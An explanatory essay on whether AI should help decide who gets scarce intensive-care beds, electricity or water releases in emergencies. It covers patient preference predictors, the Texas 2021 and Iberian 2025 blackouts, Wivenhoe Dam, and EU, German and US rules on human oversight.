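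Whether a patient may refuse AI should depend on what the AI is for. If software would help diagnose Anna and a doctor could manage without it, she should be free to refuse, because she bears most of the risk. If software instead ranks her against another patient, Ben, her refusal also affects him.

In the earlier invented example, the AI picked the patient with the better chance in 80 per cent of pairs and doctors did so in 60 per cent. If Ben, who has the worse chance, could insist on a human decision, his chance of survival would rise from 18 to 26 per cent, because doctors would more often give him the bed by mistake. Anna's would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. The patients with most to gain from such a right would be those whom an accurate system ranked low.

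A moral right to insist on a human decision, or on the AI's, would therefore give some patients power over other people's chances of getting a bed. It seems fairer for a community to choose one method for everybody before anyone knows who will need one. This argument doesn't settle what legal rights patients have.

Patients can still have some control when the same method applies to everyone. The hospital can tell them that it uses AI, let them or their families correct the patient's record, and give them someone to question. In Aachen, 46 per cent of patients wanted to know if AI helped to select patients, while 81 per cent wanted to know if it helped with diagnosis. Hospitals should probably tell everyone anyway, and before a crisis, because many patients will be too ill to take it in during one.

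### When the patient is unconscious

Suppose Anna arrives unconscious. If she would have refused intensive care, giving her the bed wrongs her, and Ben may die without it. The problem is common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when important decisions come up.

Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of guidance. Doctors and relatives should first follow any wishes the patient expressed earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a document that gives instructions for this situation. If she left none, they should work out what she would have wanted from her values and past choices. They should choose whatever is best for her only if nobody knows enough to work that out. Ethicists call the middle step substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates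 the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others ought to choose the same.

Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a review of 16 studies in which relatives or other chosen representatives guessed what patients would want in imagined emergencies and were right about 68 per cent of the time. Representatives whom patients had picked themselves did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that physicians did worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that relatives are no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh, since random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71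 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule that used no information about the person. The rule was that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise do not. On a set of fairly easy cases, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and relatives were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

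### Programs that predict a patient's wishes

A *patient preference predictor* refines this approach. Researchers survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, and a program looks for patterns. When a patient cannot speak, doctors enter her details and the program estimates how likely she is to want a given treatment.

The first patient preference predictor built with machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on data likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their own partners did, and the best was right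 70.6 per cent of the time. Whether that is impressive depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a program that always predicted yes would be right 65 per cent of the time.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further by training a language model on a patient's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and perhaps social media posts. Doctors and relatives could ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. Earp and colleagues have not yet finished and tested a prototype. In a study they cite, a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy, but predicting someone's opinions may be easier than predicting what they would want in a coma.

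### Whether to use the predictions

The case for predictors is strongest when a patient has no relatives or when the relatives disagree. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a 26-year-old woman who never regained awareness after her heart stopped. She had left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted to go on living. A prediction would give them some evidence beyond their own impressions and might relieve them of some guilt.

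Critics answer that relying on a statistic about similar people does not respect this woman's own reasons. A personalised model partly meets this objection. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father had after a stroke. His family could check that the email exists and discuss whether he still meant it, so the email is more useful to them than the prediction. But training such a model means searching through private messages, and people's posts may show how they wanted to look more than what they valued. Earp and colleagues propose that patients decide in advance which data to include.

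Funer and Hempeler's deeper objection, which draws on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, is that an advance directive is an act of choice as well as evidence of a preference. A person who signs one has made a decision, and even a perfect prediction of what she would have decided is not her decision. This seems right, and it explains why a directive should override a prediction. It gives less reason to prefer a relative's guess to a prediction, because the patient did not make that choice either, unless she appointed the relative to make it.

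In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using a predictor, but participants thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. If many relatives decide this way, real decisions may match patients' wishes less often than the 68 per cent found in studies that asked people to predict those wishes.

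Participants also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minorities. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. The predictions of a model trained on such records could reflect a group's distrust of hospitals rather than an individual's wishes.

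The fear of being denied care is especially reasonable in a crisis, when every patient who would refuse treatment frees a bed. Suppose 80 of 100 unconscious patients would want intensive care and 20 would not, and a predictor is right about 70 per cent of each group. It will label 38 patients as refusing, 24 of whom would have wanted treatment. A hospital that dropped all 38 from its ranking would wrongly deny those 24 any chance of a bed. A predicted refusal is a good reason to phone the family or search for a directive, but at this level of accuracy it should not remove anyone from the ranking.

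People could avoid much of this by deciding while they are well. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in a directive whether they prefer to rely on a relative or a predictor. Anyone who chose the predictor would exercise their autonomy by delegating. Other researchers, cited by Earp and colleagues, propose that the program draft the directive and the person correct it. Anna could then cross out anything it got wrong about her, which nobody else could do with certainty once she was unconscious.

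## Power, water and other essential services

Households cannot refuse a power cut the way a patient can refuse a ventilator, either in person or through instructions left in case of unconsciousness, because utilities disconnect whole neighbourhoods and seldom know who lives in them. How far anyone can deliberate about a power cut depends mostly on the time available. When a grid is collapsing, relays disconnect customers within fractions of a second. In a slower shortage, operators have minutes to order cuts and rotate them. Utilities have hours or days to decide whether to shut off lines that might start a wildfire, and dam engineers may have as long to decide how much water to release from a filling reservoir.

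### How automatic load shedding works

All the generators on a grid spin in step, at a frequency of 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid.

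The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, has several automatic defences against this. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, written with the federal energy regulator, describes how they work:

1. As the frequency starts to drop, plants with capacity to spare raise their output. A plant that can produce 500 MW and is already producing 475 has only 25 to offer.
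2. At 59.7 Hz, large customers that have signed up for this service disconnect.
3. At 59.3 Hz, relays cut off a first block of ordinary customers, about 5 per cent of demand.
4. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut further blocks at lower thresholds until demand matches supply.

A relay only compares the grid's frequency with a set threshold. People make the moral choice earlier, when they decide which lines get a relay, what threshold each relay uses, and which customers are exempt. Texas utilities, for instance, exempted hospitals and police stations from cuts.

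The Texas list also contained a serious factual mistake. NERC found that utilities had failed to mark as critical most of the gas production and processing sites it surveyed. When utilities cut power to these sites, less gas reached power stations, and the power shortage got worse. Nobody knows by how much, because the weather was cutting off gas sites at the same time. Software that traced which power stations depended on which gas sites might have caught the mistake months earlier, leaving people plenty of time to check its results.

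Exempting some customers also makes the cuts longer for everybody else. Texas reserves lines carrying at least 25 per cent of demand for the relays, and operators try not to cut those lines by hand, because the relays would then have nothing left to disconnect. If critical services make up another 25 per cent, the customers left to share the cuts account for only half of demand. At one point ERCOT needed to cut about 28 per cent of demand, so households in that half would have been without power 56 per cent of the time, twice as long as if everyone had taken a turn. Households on the reserved lines probably don't know that they are among the first to lose power in a sudden collapse and among the last in a slow shortage.

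### Texas, February 2021

Early on 15 February 2021, freezing weather was knocking out Texas power plants faster than ERCOT's operators could respond. The operators ordered cuts of 1,000 MW in customer demand at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 MW at 1:45. In the five minutes after 1:44 the grid lost a further 1,712 MW of generation, and at 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz. This started a nine-minute timer on plants producing about 17,000 MW. If the timer had run out, those plants would have disconnected and perhaps blacked out the entire grid. Between 1:50 and 2:00 the operators ordered another 8,500 MW of cuts, and the frequency climbed back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below it.

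People saved the grid that night, with little help from the relays. The relays were set to act at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency bottomed out at 59.304, so only about 276 MW tripped. The frequency could have stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz until the timer ran out, while the automatic defences did almost nothing. NERC has since recommended coordinating the relay and timer settings.

ERCOT's operators could decide how much power to cut and when, and local transmission companies picked the lines. They could not import much power, because ERCOT's links to other grids carry at most 1,220 MW, while an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for over two days. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators had urged plant owners to prepare for winter, but many had not done enough. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW, and utilities struggled to rotate them. More than 4.5 million people lost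 power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes, the kind of customer a priority list is supposed to protect.

An AI program that predicted further plant failures might have ordered a larger power cut at 1:45, when the operators asked for less than the grid was losing. But cutting too much leaves people in the cold unnecessarily, and by 2:30 ERCOT was already restoring 1,500 MW. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk of a total blackout is worth taking to keep more homes heated. People can make that decision before winter, and software could then apply it faster than an operator.

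Operators' discretion also helped that night. At 4:17 a.m., MISO's lines were so congested that it could have curtailed power flowing west to a neighbouring grid. Its operators knew that this neighbour and Texas were in trouble, so they held off until 7:30 while another grid operator took some wind farms offline to relieve the lines. Software designed only to protect MISO's own lines would not have taken trouble on other grids into account. Its designers could have programmed it to do so, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

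### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), in which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the official investigation. High voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and made others disconnect. The frequency collapsed only after this, passing all six of Spain's thresholds for cutting off customers in about a second and a half. The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help, because load shedding corrects a shortage of power, not excessive voltage. It may even have made things worse, since lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

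The cascade took less than half a minute, so the operators had to make any decisions before it began. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, describes their actions in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). From 12:03 they countered unusual swings in power and voltage by connecting more lines and reducing exports. They also switched off shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, because the swings were already lowering it. These measures stopped the swings but tended to raise the voltage. When it began to climb after 12:22, the operators started switching reactors back on and chose a gas plant in the south to help steady it. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, but the grid collapsed at 12:33.

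Sources disagree about whether they should have acted sooner. Red Eléctrica found nothing significant before noon and blames power plants that failed to control voltage as the rules required. *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, said earlier action on voltage could have averted the point of no return. ENTSO-E found several interacting causes and assigned no blame, but it dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30. Its investigation deserves more trust than Red Eléctrica's account, since the company is defending itself, although warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards. If software had flagged the variations at 10:30, even the slow gas plant could have been running by noon.

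Automation could also have helped in the last minutes. Only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and ENTSO-E reports that staff could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand. The need for speed is a strong reason to automate this step. The view that a person must decide who goes without electricity is no objection, because connecting a reactor does not cut off anyone's power.

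After the collapse, the operators again had hours to make decisions. They restored about half of Spain's demand by 10:30 that evening and nearly all of it by seven the next morning. Deciding which areas get power back first is also a form of rationing, and it leaves much more room for human judgement than the collapse did.

### Cutting power to prevent a fire

In dry regions such as California, utilities sometimes shut off power lines before a windstorm because a damaged line can start a wildfire. Unlike rationing, these shutoffs happen when there is enough electricity for everyone. The utility causes an outage that is certain to harm people in order to prevent a fire that might not have happened.

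Suppose a power line has a 2 per cent chance of starting a fire that would kill ten people on average, while shutting it off would cause an expected 0.1 deaths, mainly among people who rely on medical equipment. Leaving the power on would cause an expected 0.2 deaths, so the utility should shut it off. If the chance of a fire were only 0.5 per cent, leaving the power on would cause an expected 0.05 deaths, and the utility should leave it on. The right decision changes at 1 per cent, so a better forecast, which AI may be able to supply, could save lives by prompting a shutoff when the risk is higher or preventing one when it is lower.

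There is little reason to let AI make the decision as well, because managers have hours to consider the forecast. They also need to check what the software is designed to minimise. A utility may have to pay enormous damages for a fire that its line starts but very little for deaths in a blackout, so software that minimised the company's costs would shut off power too often.

### The manual and the engineers at Wivenhoe Dam

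Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water upstream of Brisbane, Australia, and protects the city from floods. In January 2011, its engineers had a manual for deciding how much water to release. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, an engineering case study, describes the manual's four strategies:

- *W1* applied while the lake was below 68.5 metres, and kept releases low enough to spare rural bridges downstream.
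- *W2* was a transition from protecting rural areas to protecting towns and the city.
- *W3* gave priority to keeping urban areas from flooding.
- *W4* applied once the engineers expected the lake to pass 74 metres. It protected the dam itself, with no limit on releases.

Like a load-shedding list, the manual ranked in advance whose losses mattered more, but its instructions for W2 were contradictory. A flowchart allowed releases that kept the river's flow below fixed limits at two places downstream. The text four pages later required the engineers to keep releases below the flow the river would naturally have reached, if that was lower. On 8 January they were already releasing more than that, so following the text would have meant reducing releases while the lake was rising.

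The dam's owner, Seqwater, reported that the engineers had sensibly skipped W2 that morning and gone straight to W3. A commission of inquiry instead concluded that they had not considered leaving W1 until the following afternoon, that they had breached the manual, and that Seqwater's report was a reconstruction of what they should have done. By 11 January the lake was on course to rise above 74 metres, and the engineers had to make large releases to protect the dam.

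Yet a consultant hired by the commission found that the engineers had reduced the flooding about as much as they could. The case study reports that this dam and another upstream lowered flood depths in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 metres. Releasing more water on 9 January might have helped more, but the engineers would have had to rely on very uncertain rain forecasts. Whether they followed the manual therefore seems to be a separate question from whether they managed the flood well.

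The courts also found it hard to say how closely engineers must follow such a manual. In 2019 a judge found that they had been negligent, partly because they had not used rainfall forecasts as the manual required. Seqwater won its appeal in 2021, and the flood victims challenged that ruling. The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) opens with a list of issues that includes how to read a manual written by flood engineers for flood engineers, and the "scope for professional judgment". According to Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, an authority was liable only if no authority in its position could have thought its conduct reasonable. The court also considered it relevant that the engineers had followed their senior colleague's strategy.

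Queensland law also protects a dam's owner from liability for what it does honestly and without negligence in following the manual's procedures (Jerrard, 2012, *Examination of Wivenhoe Dam*). This protects people who follow a reasonable rule that turns out badly, but it gives the owner a reason to want its engineers to follow the manual even when they doubt it. A similar protection for utilities that followed an AI's recommendation would give operators a reason not to question it.

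Programmers writing software to manage the flood would have had to choose between the flowchart and the text, and testing the software on simulated floods would probably have exposed the contradiction. The case study recommends that engineers test their manuals in a similar way. Software would also have recorded which strategy it was using, which the engineers failed to do when they increased releases on 9 January. But if the programmers had coded the text without noticing the problem, the software would have held back water as the lake rose, which an experienced engineer can see is absurd.

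### AI in the control room

Most AI near the controls of essential services predicts and warns. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance with seven other agencies. It describes machine-learning models that look for faults, predict when equipment will need maintenance or recommend actions to operators. Language models are mostly used in business offices, on data exported from the plant. Grid operators who use GridOptions still choose the plan themselves.

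NERC had already said in a 2024 white paper that the operator should have the final say. This is hard to guarantee because suppliers now build AI into equipment, including models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave, and an operator can't overrule software she doesn't know is there. The nine agencies therefore urge utilities to make suppliers disclose any AI in their products and to keep the ability to disable it themselves.

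The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved, though they do not rule out AI that acts on its own. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices it. One way to keep a person involved is to build in *human intervention points*. For example, an AI system at a waterworks might adjust the pumps within agreed limits, but stop and call an operator if the pressure reached a threshold or a second sensor disagreed with the first.

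Utilities should also be able to return to manual operation or ordinary automation if the AI fails. In a slow emergency like the one at Wivenhoe, people could take over. In Spain they would have had seconds, so the only useful fallback would have been another automatic system. Stopping to call an operator during a frequency collapse would just delay the response.

Returning to manual operation also requires people who still know how to do it. The agencies warn that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose this skill, and suggest training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Practice matters most for rare events, like the one ERCOT's operators faced. After the 2021 disaster, Texas passed a law providing for at least one load-shedding drill every summer and every winter. A utility that installs AI will need such drills even more,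 and should hold some with the AI switched off.

The agencies' firmest warning is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They define safety as preventing physical harm to people and property, so choosing which district loses power is arguably a safety decision. Their two main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information.

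Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so unreliability is a weaker objection to using them than it was. But the agencies also worry that attackers could manipulate a model with hidden instructions, and that investigators could struggle to work out why it acted as it did. Greater accuracy does not remove either problem. There is also little evidence about how language models perform in a real grid collapse, because these are rare. For now, it makes more sense to use them before an emergency. A language model asked to look for inconsistencies in the Wivenhoe manual might well have found the one that confused the engineers, and they could have checked the answer by turning four pages. The agencies' guidance is voluntary and separate from any legal requirements.

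### Respecting people the operator will never meet

Susienka thinks somebody should endorse a life-and-death decision for the particular person it affects. Nobody could have done this for 4.5 million Texans, because an official who gave each of them one minute would have needed more than eight years.

Dignity can still matter on the grid, because we can show recognition respect to people we will never meet. A driver who slows down near a school respects children she can't see. In the same way, people who write a load-shedding list can ask who would suffer most, count everyone equally, and refuse to black out the same poor district every time just because its residents complain least. Afterwards they can explain their choices in public. They cannot judge each person's case individually, so if dignity requires that, every large blackout violates it, whether or not anyone uses AI.

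Keeping a person at the controls does little to secure this kind of respect. Entergy's human controllers in New Orleans didn't consider whom their breakers served, though they had a good excuse because the grid was close to failing. A machine following a well-made list would have treated those customers with more respect, or at least carried out the respect of the people who made the list.

The people who write the list, by contrast, have months to think and can consult the communities affected, and their choices apply to everyone in the area. AI could help them by finding overlooked gas sites or by showing which neighbourhoods a draft would hit hardest. But if they let AI rank the neighbourhoods and approved the result without reading it, they would give up the only stage at which people have time to weigh the decision properly. The argument for human decisions about the grid is therefore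 strong before an emergency but weak during one.

Electricity also differs from an intensive-care bed because people can share a shortage of it. Anna and Ben cannot each have half the bed, but four districts can each go without power for an hour. Taking turns is fairer than leaving one district without power for four hours, and it can save lives. Suppose each district has 100 people whose medical equipment has a two-hour battery. If the districts take turns, no batteries run out, but if one district loses power for all four hours, 100 do. An AI that counted only household-hours without power would rate the two plans equally.

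### People who depend on medical equipment

For someone on a home ventilator or oxygen machine, losing power can be as dangerous as losing a hospital bed. The operator doesn't know who these people are, but the utility could find out. After the 2021 blackouts, Texas required utilities to tell customers about load shedding and how to apply for critical-care status. The register only includes people who apply, so it may miss someone who has just come home from hospital or can't manage the form.

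Being on it may not keep a household's power on either, because utilities usually cut a whole feeder and can spare one house only by sparing all its neighbours. If a feeder serves 1,500 households and one household in 500 has medical equipment, the average feeder has three such households. If they are spread at random, about 95 per cent of feeders have at least one, and a utility that exempted all those feeders would have almost nothing left to cut. It can reasonably exempt a nursing home or a district like Eastfield, where many people with medical equipment live close together, but most others need some other protection.

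How a utility can help people who rely on electrical medical equipment depends on how much warning it has. Before a planned shutoff, it can call everyone on the register, deliver batteries, and arrange transport to somewhere with power. During rotating cuts, it can keep each outage shorter than the battery life and send someone to check on people who don't answer the phone. Automatic relays cut power without warning, so anyone who needs a battery must already have one. Society benefits when a few customers lose power to save the grid, so it seems unfair to make the most vulnerable of them buy their own protection.

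AI could help with much of this work by matching the register to the feeders, estimating when each battery will run out, and calling thousands of people at once, though the utility would then hold sensitive medical data. The control room should still not simply help whoever calls first. If a man calls to say that his wife's ventilator has an hour left, the staff should send help immediately. But restoring his feeder by blacking out another could put someone who is unable to call in the same danger.

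## What laws and professional rules require

Software that decided which of those callers should get an ambulance first would count as high-risk under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers and users have to meet extra requirements, including human oversight. Some other rules go further and require a person to make the decision, while others only require a person to review the AI's output. Few lawmakers had a shortage of beds or electricity in mind when they wrote these rules.

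### What counts as high-risk in Europe

*Annex III* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists high-risk uses of AI. The list includes AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters and ambulances, or triages emergency patients. It also includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

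An AI system can be high-risk even when a doctor stays in charge. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk even though it only assists, while one that only transcribes the calls is not. Developers can claim an exemption for some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which includes predicting their health. Triage software that only displayed Anna's chance of survival would therefore probably still be high-risk.

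The draft excludes software that estimates patients' healing time to help a hospital manage its beds. The exclusion is reasonable on an ordinary day, but when the hospital is full, the same estimates could influence who gets the last bed. A hospital that used the software for triage could take on the developer's legal duties, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider.

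The AI Act probably does not cover simple scores. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which would include a frequency relay and a program that adds up SOFA points. The Act would not apply even if a hospital let such a program assign ventilators without human supervision.

The Commission's draft is narrower for essential services. AI counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a national government has designated the company using it as critical. Tools that only inform or support operators don't count. GridOptions would probably fall outside the high-risk category, although a comparable advisory tool for emergency calls would fall inside it.

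The Eastfield system might escape for the same reason, since it only ranks districts for an operator. But two months after the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that AI qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A bad ranking could do that. The utility might reply that software that doesn't account for oxygen machines because nobody gave it the data is working as designed, and so has not failed. Accepting that argument would be a poor result, because the residents would be in the same danger whether or not the software had failed in the legal sense.

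### Human oversight and when it starts

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override its decisions and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

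These duties cover information, competence and authority to refuse, three of the features that distinguish making a real decision from simply signing off. Article 14 does not set a minimum time for considering a case or protect doctors from being penalised for overruling the system.

The AI Act also does not require a person to approve each decision, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. For those systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such requirement for triage, so it would allow a hospital to let AI give Anna the bed, provided that a competent specialist was overseeing the system and could reverse the decision.

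Even these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that predicts a patient's survival may well be a medical device, so the later date could apply to hospital triage software.

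Systems already on the market are exempt from the oversight duties unless their developers significantly change the design, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy triage software in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the duties would not apply to it. However, even older systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

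The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. Ben could ask what part the AI played in refusing him, but a resident of Eastfield could not, because the right does not cover critical infrastructure.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

European data protection law is stricter and already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so Ben would not have to object first. The July amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the GDPR unaffected.

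The exceptions to this prohibition are narrow when a decision relies on health data. The hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allows the practice for reasons of substantial public interest, along with safeguards for the patient's rights. Without such a law, it could not let AI choose between Anna and Ben unless both agreed. The GDPR therefore gives each patient much the same power over the other's chances that seemed unfair when considered as a moral right. A parliament could remove that power by passing a law on automated triage, which would at least force a public debate.

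European data protection authorities have advised that a decision can still be "solely" automated if a human's involvement is only a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when they decide whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a survival score that triage officers almost always followed might be an automated decision even if an officer signed every form. A court might treat triage differently from lending, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on signatures alone.

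Article 22 has little bearing on most power cuts, because a utility can disconnect a feeder without using personal data. It might apply if the utility used its register of people with medical equipment to choose which feeders to spare.

### Germany's two doctors

For almost three years, German law explicitly required doctors to make triage decisions together. The Federal Constitutional Court had ruled in 2021 that parliament must protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care runs short. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which applied to shortages caused by infectious disease. Doctors had to base their decisions on patients' current, short-term chances of survival and could not count age, disability or frailty against them. They also could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another.

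Two experienced intensive-care specialists had to assess the patients independently and then agree. If they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided. Anna would have got the bed under this law, but only after at least two doctors had examined both patients and chosen her.

In an order published in November 2025, the court declared section 5c void because it infringed health workers' freedom to practise their occupation, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the constitution may in principle permit such limits on doctors, but the federal government lacked the power to impose these. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners stress in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that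 the court did not examine the substance of the law, and they want the states to agree on uniform protections.

The doctors who brought the case included two emergency and intensive-care physicians from Bremerhaven. Their regional medical chamber welcomed the result in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom of treatment has a high value", 2025).

The ruling protects doctors' freedom against a parliament that oversteps its powers. The case was not about AI, and the ruling does not give Ben a right to have a doctor decide his case, so it is not a reason to keep AI out of triage. The court did not reject the idea of requiring two doctors, so the states may be able to bring it back. It also did not authorise hospitals to automate triage, which the GDPR still restricts. In practice, Germany lost its clearest legal statement that people must make these decisions,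 for reasons unrelated to whether people should make them.

### American state laws

Several American states reserve certain decisions about care for clinicians, mostly in insurance. A 2024 California law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. In 2025, Texas barred companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

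Arizona's law, also from 2025, comes closest to distinguishing between making a decision and merely signing it. An insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A director who approved whatever the software proposed would break the law even if they signed every denial.

None of these laws would help Ben, because his insurer has not refused to pay for anything. They are also a weak precedent for triage. An insurer saves money by refusing care and usually has time for a proper review, whereas a hospital that refuses Ben gives the bed to Anna and may have only minutes to choose.

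Fewer state laws concern treatment itself. In 2025, Illinois barred therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and required them to review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Texas lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. Illinois therefore requires a human to make the decision, while Texas requires only human review. Neither law deals with choosing between patients.

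### Professional bodies, UNESCO and the British government

The World Medical Association and the American Medical Association insist on a physician's review, while nursing associations focus more on relationships and accountability. The International Council of Nurses, in its 2021 code of ethics, asks nurses to ensure that AI and care robots support human relationships without replacing them. The American Nurses Association, in its 2022 position on AI, treats the technology as an adjunct to nurses' knowledge and skill, and holds nurses accountable for their decisions even when they use it.

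These bodies know the work better than most legislators. They also represent people whose jobs and authority AI might reduce, so their agreement that clinicians should stay in charge is weaker evidence than it looks.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has no such interest. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It says a human should make the final decision where the outcome may be irreversible or a matter of life and death. The Recommendation is the clearest international support for the view that a human must decide, but it does not bind governments. It also accepts that people may cede control in limited contexts because AI is more effective, as long as they remain responsible. Supporters of preset rules could fairly cite that passage.

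On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. The proposal is not a law, and it would require human oversight rather than a human decision in each case, so an automatic triage system with a working off switch could satisfy it. For utilities, the nine-agency guidance and NERC's white paper recommend more human involvement than that, but neither is binding.

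### Exceptions for emergencies

Most of these rules make no special provision for a crisis in which nobody has time to decide.

| Rule | What it requires | Exception for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Human oversight, with the power to override | Only for official approval of the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement in the decision, unless the patient consents or a law allows otherwise | None |
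| German section 5c, now void | A decision by two doctors | Only for consulting an expert on a patient's disability or other illnesses |
| California, Arizona and Texas insurance laws | A human decision to refuse cover | None, though California sets a shorter deadline for urgent cases |
| Illinois therapy law | A human decision about therapy | None |
| Texas rules on treatment | Human review of AI-generated records | Only for telling the patient, which can wait |
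| World Medical Association | A physician's review before AI affects care | Possibly, through its allowance for well-defined tasks |
| Nurses' codes | Human accountability | None |
| UNESCO | A final human decision | None, but it applies only "as a rule" |
| British proposal | The ability to step in | None |

To protect life and health, the AI Act lets a national authority allow a system to be used before its developer has completed the usual approval. Civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life may start using a system first and apply for permission afterwards. The Act still requires human oversight in both cases.

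The GDPR is less flexible. If Anna arrives unconscious, the hospital may use her medical records without her consent to save her life, but that permission does not cover decisions about her made by a machine alone. This causes little difficulty when a specialist can reach her bedside in ten minutes, but it would cause more after an explosion with hundreds of casualties, when software might have to direct the few available ambulances within seconds.

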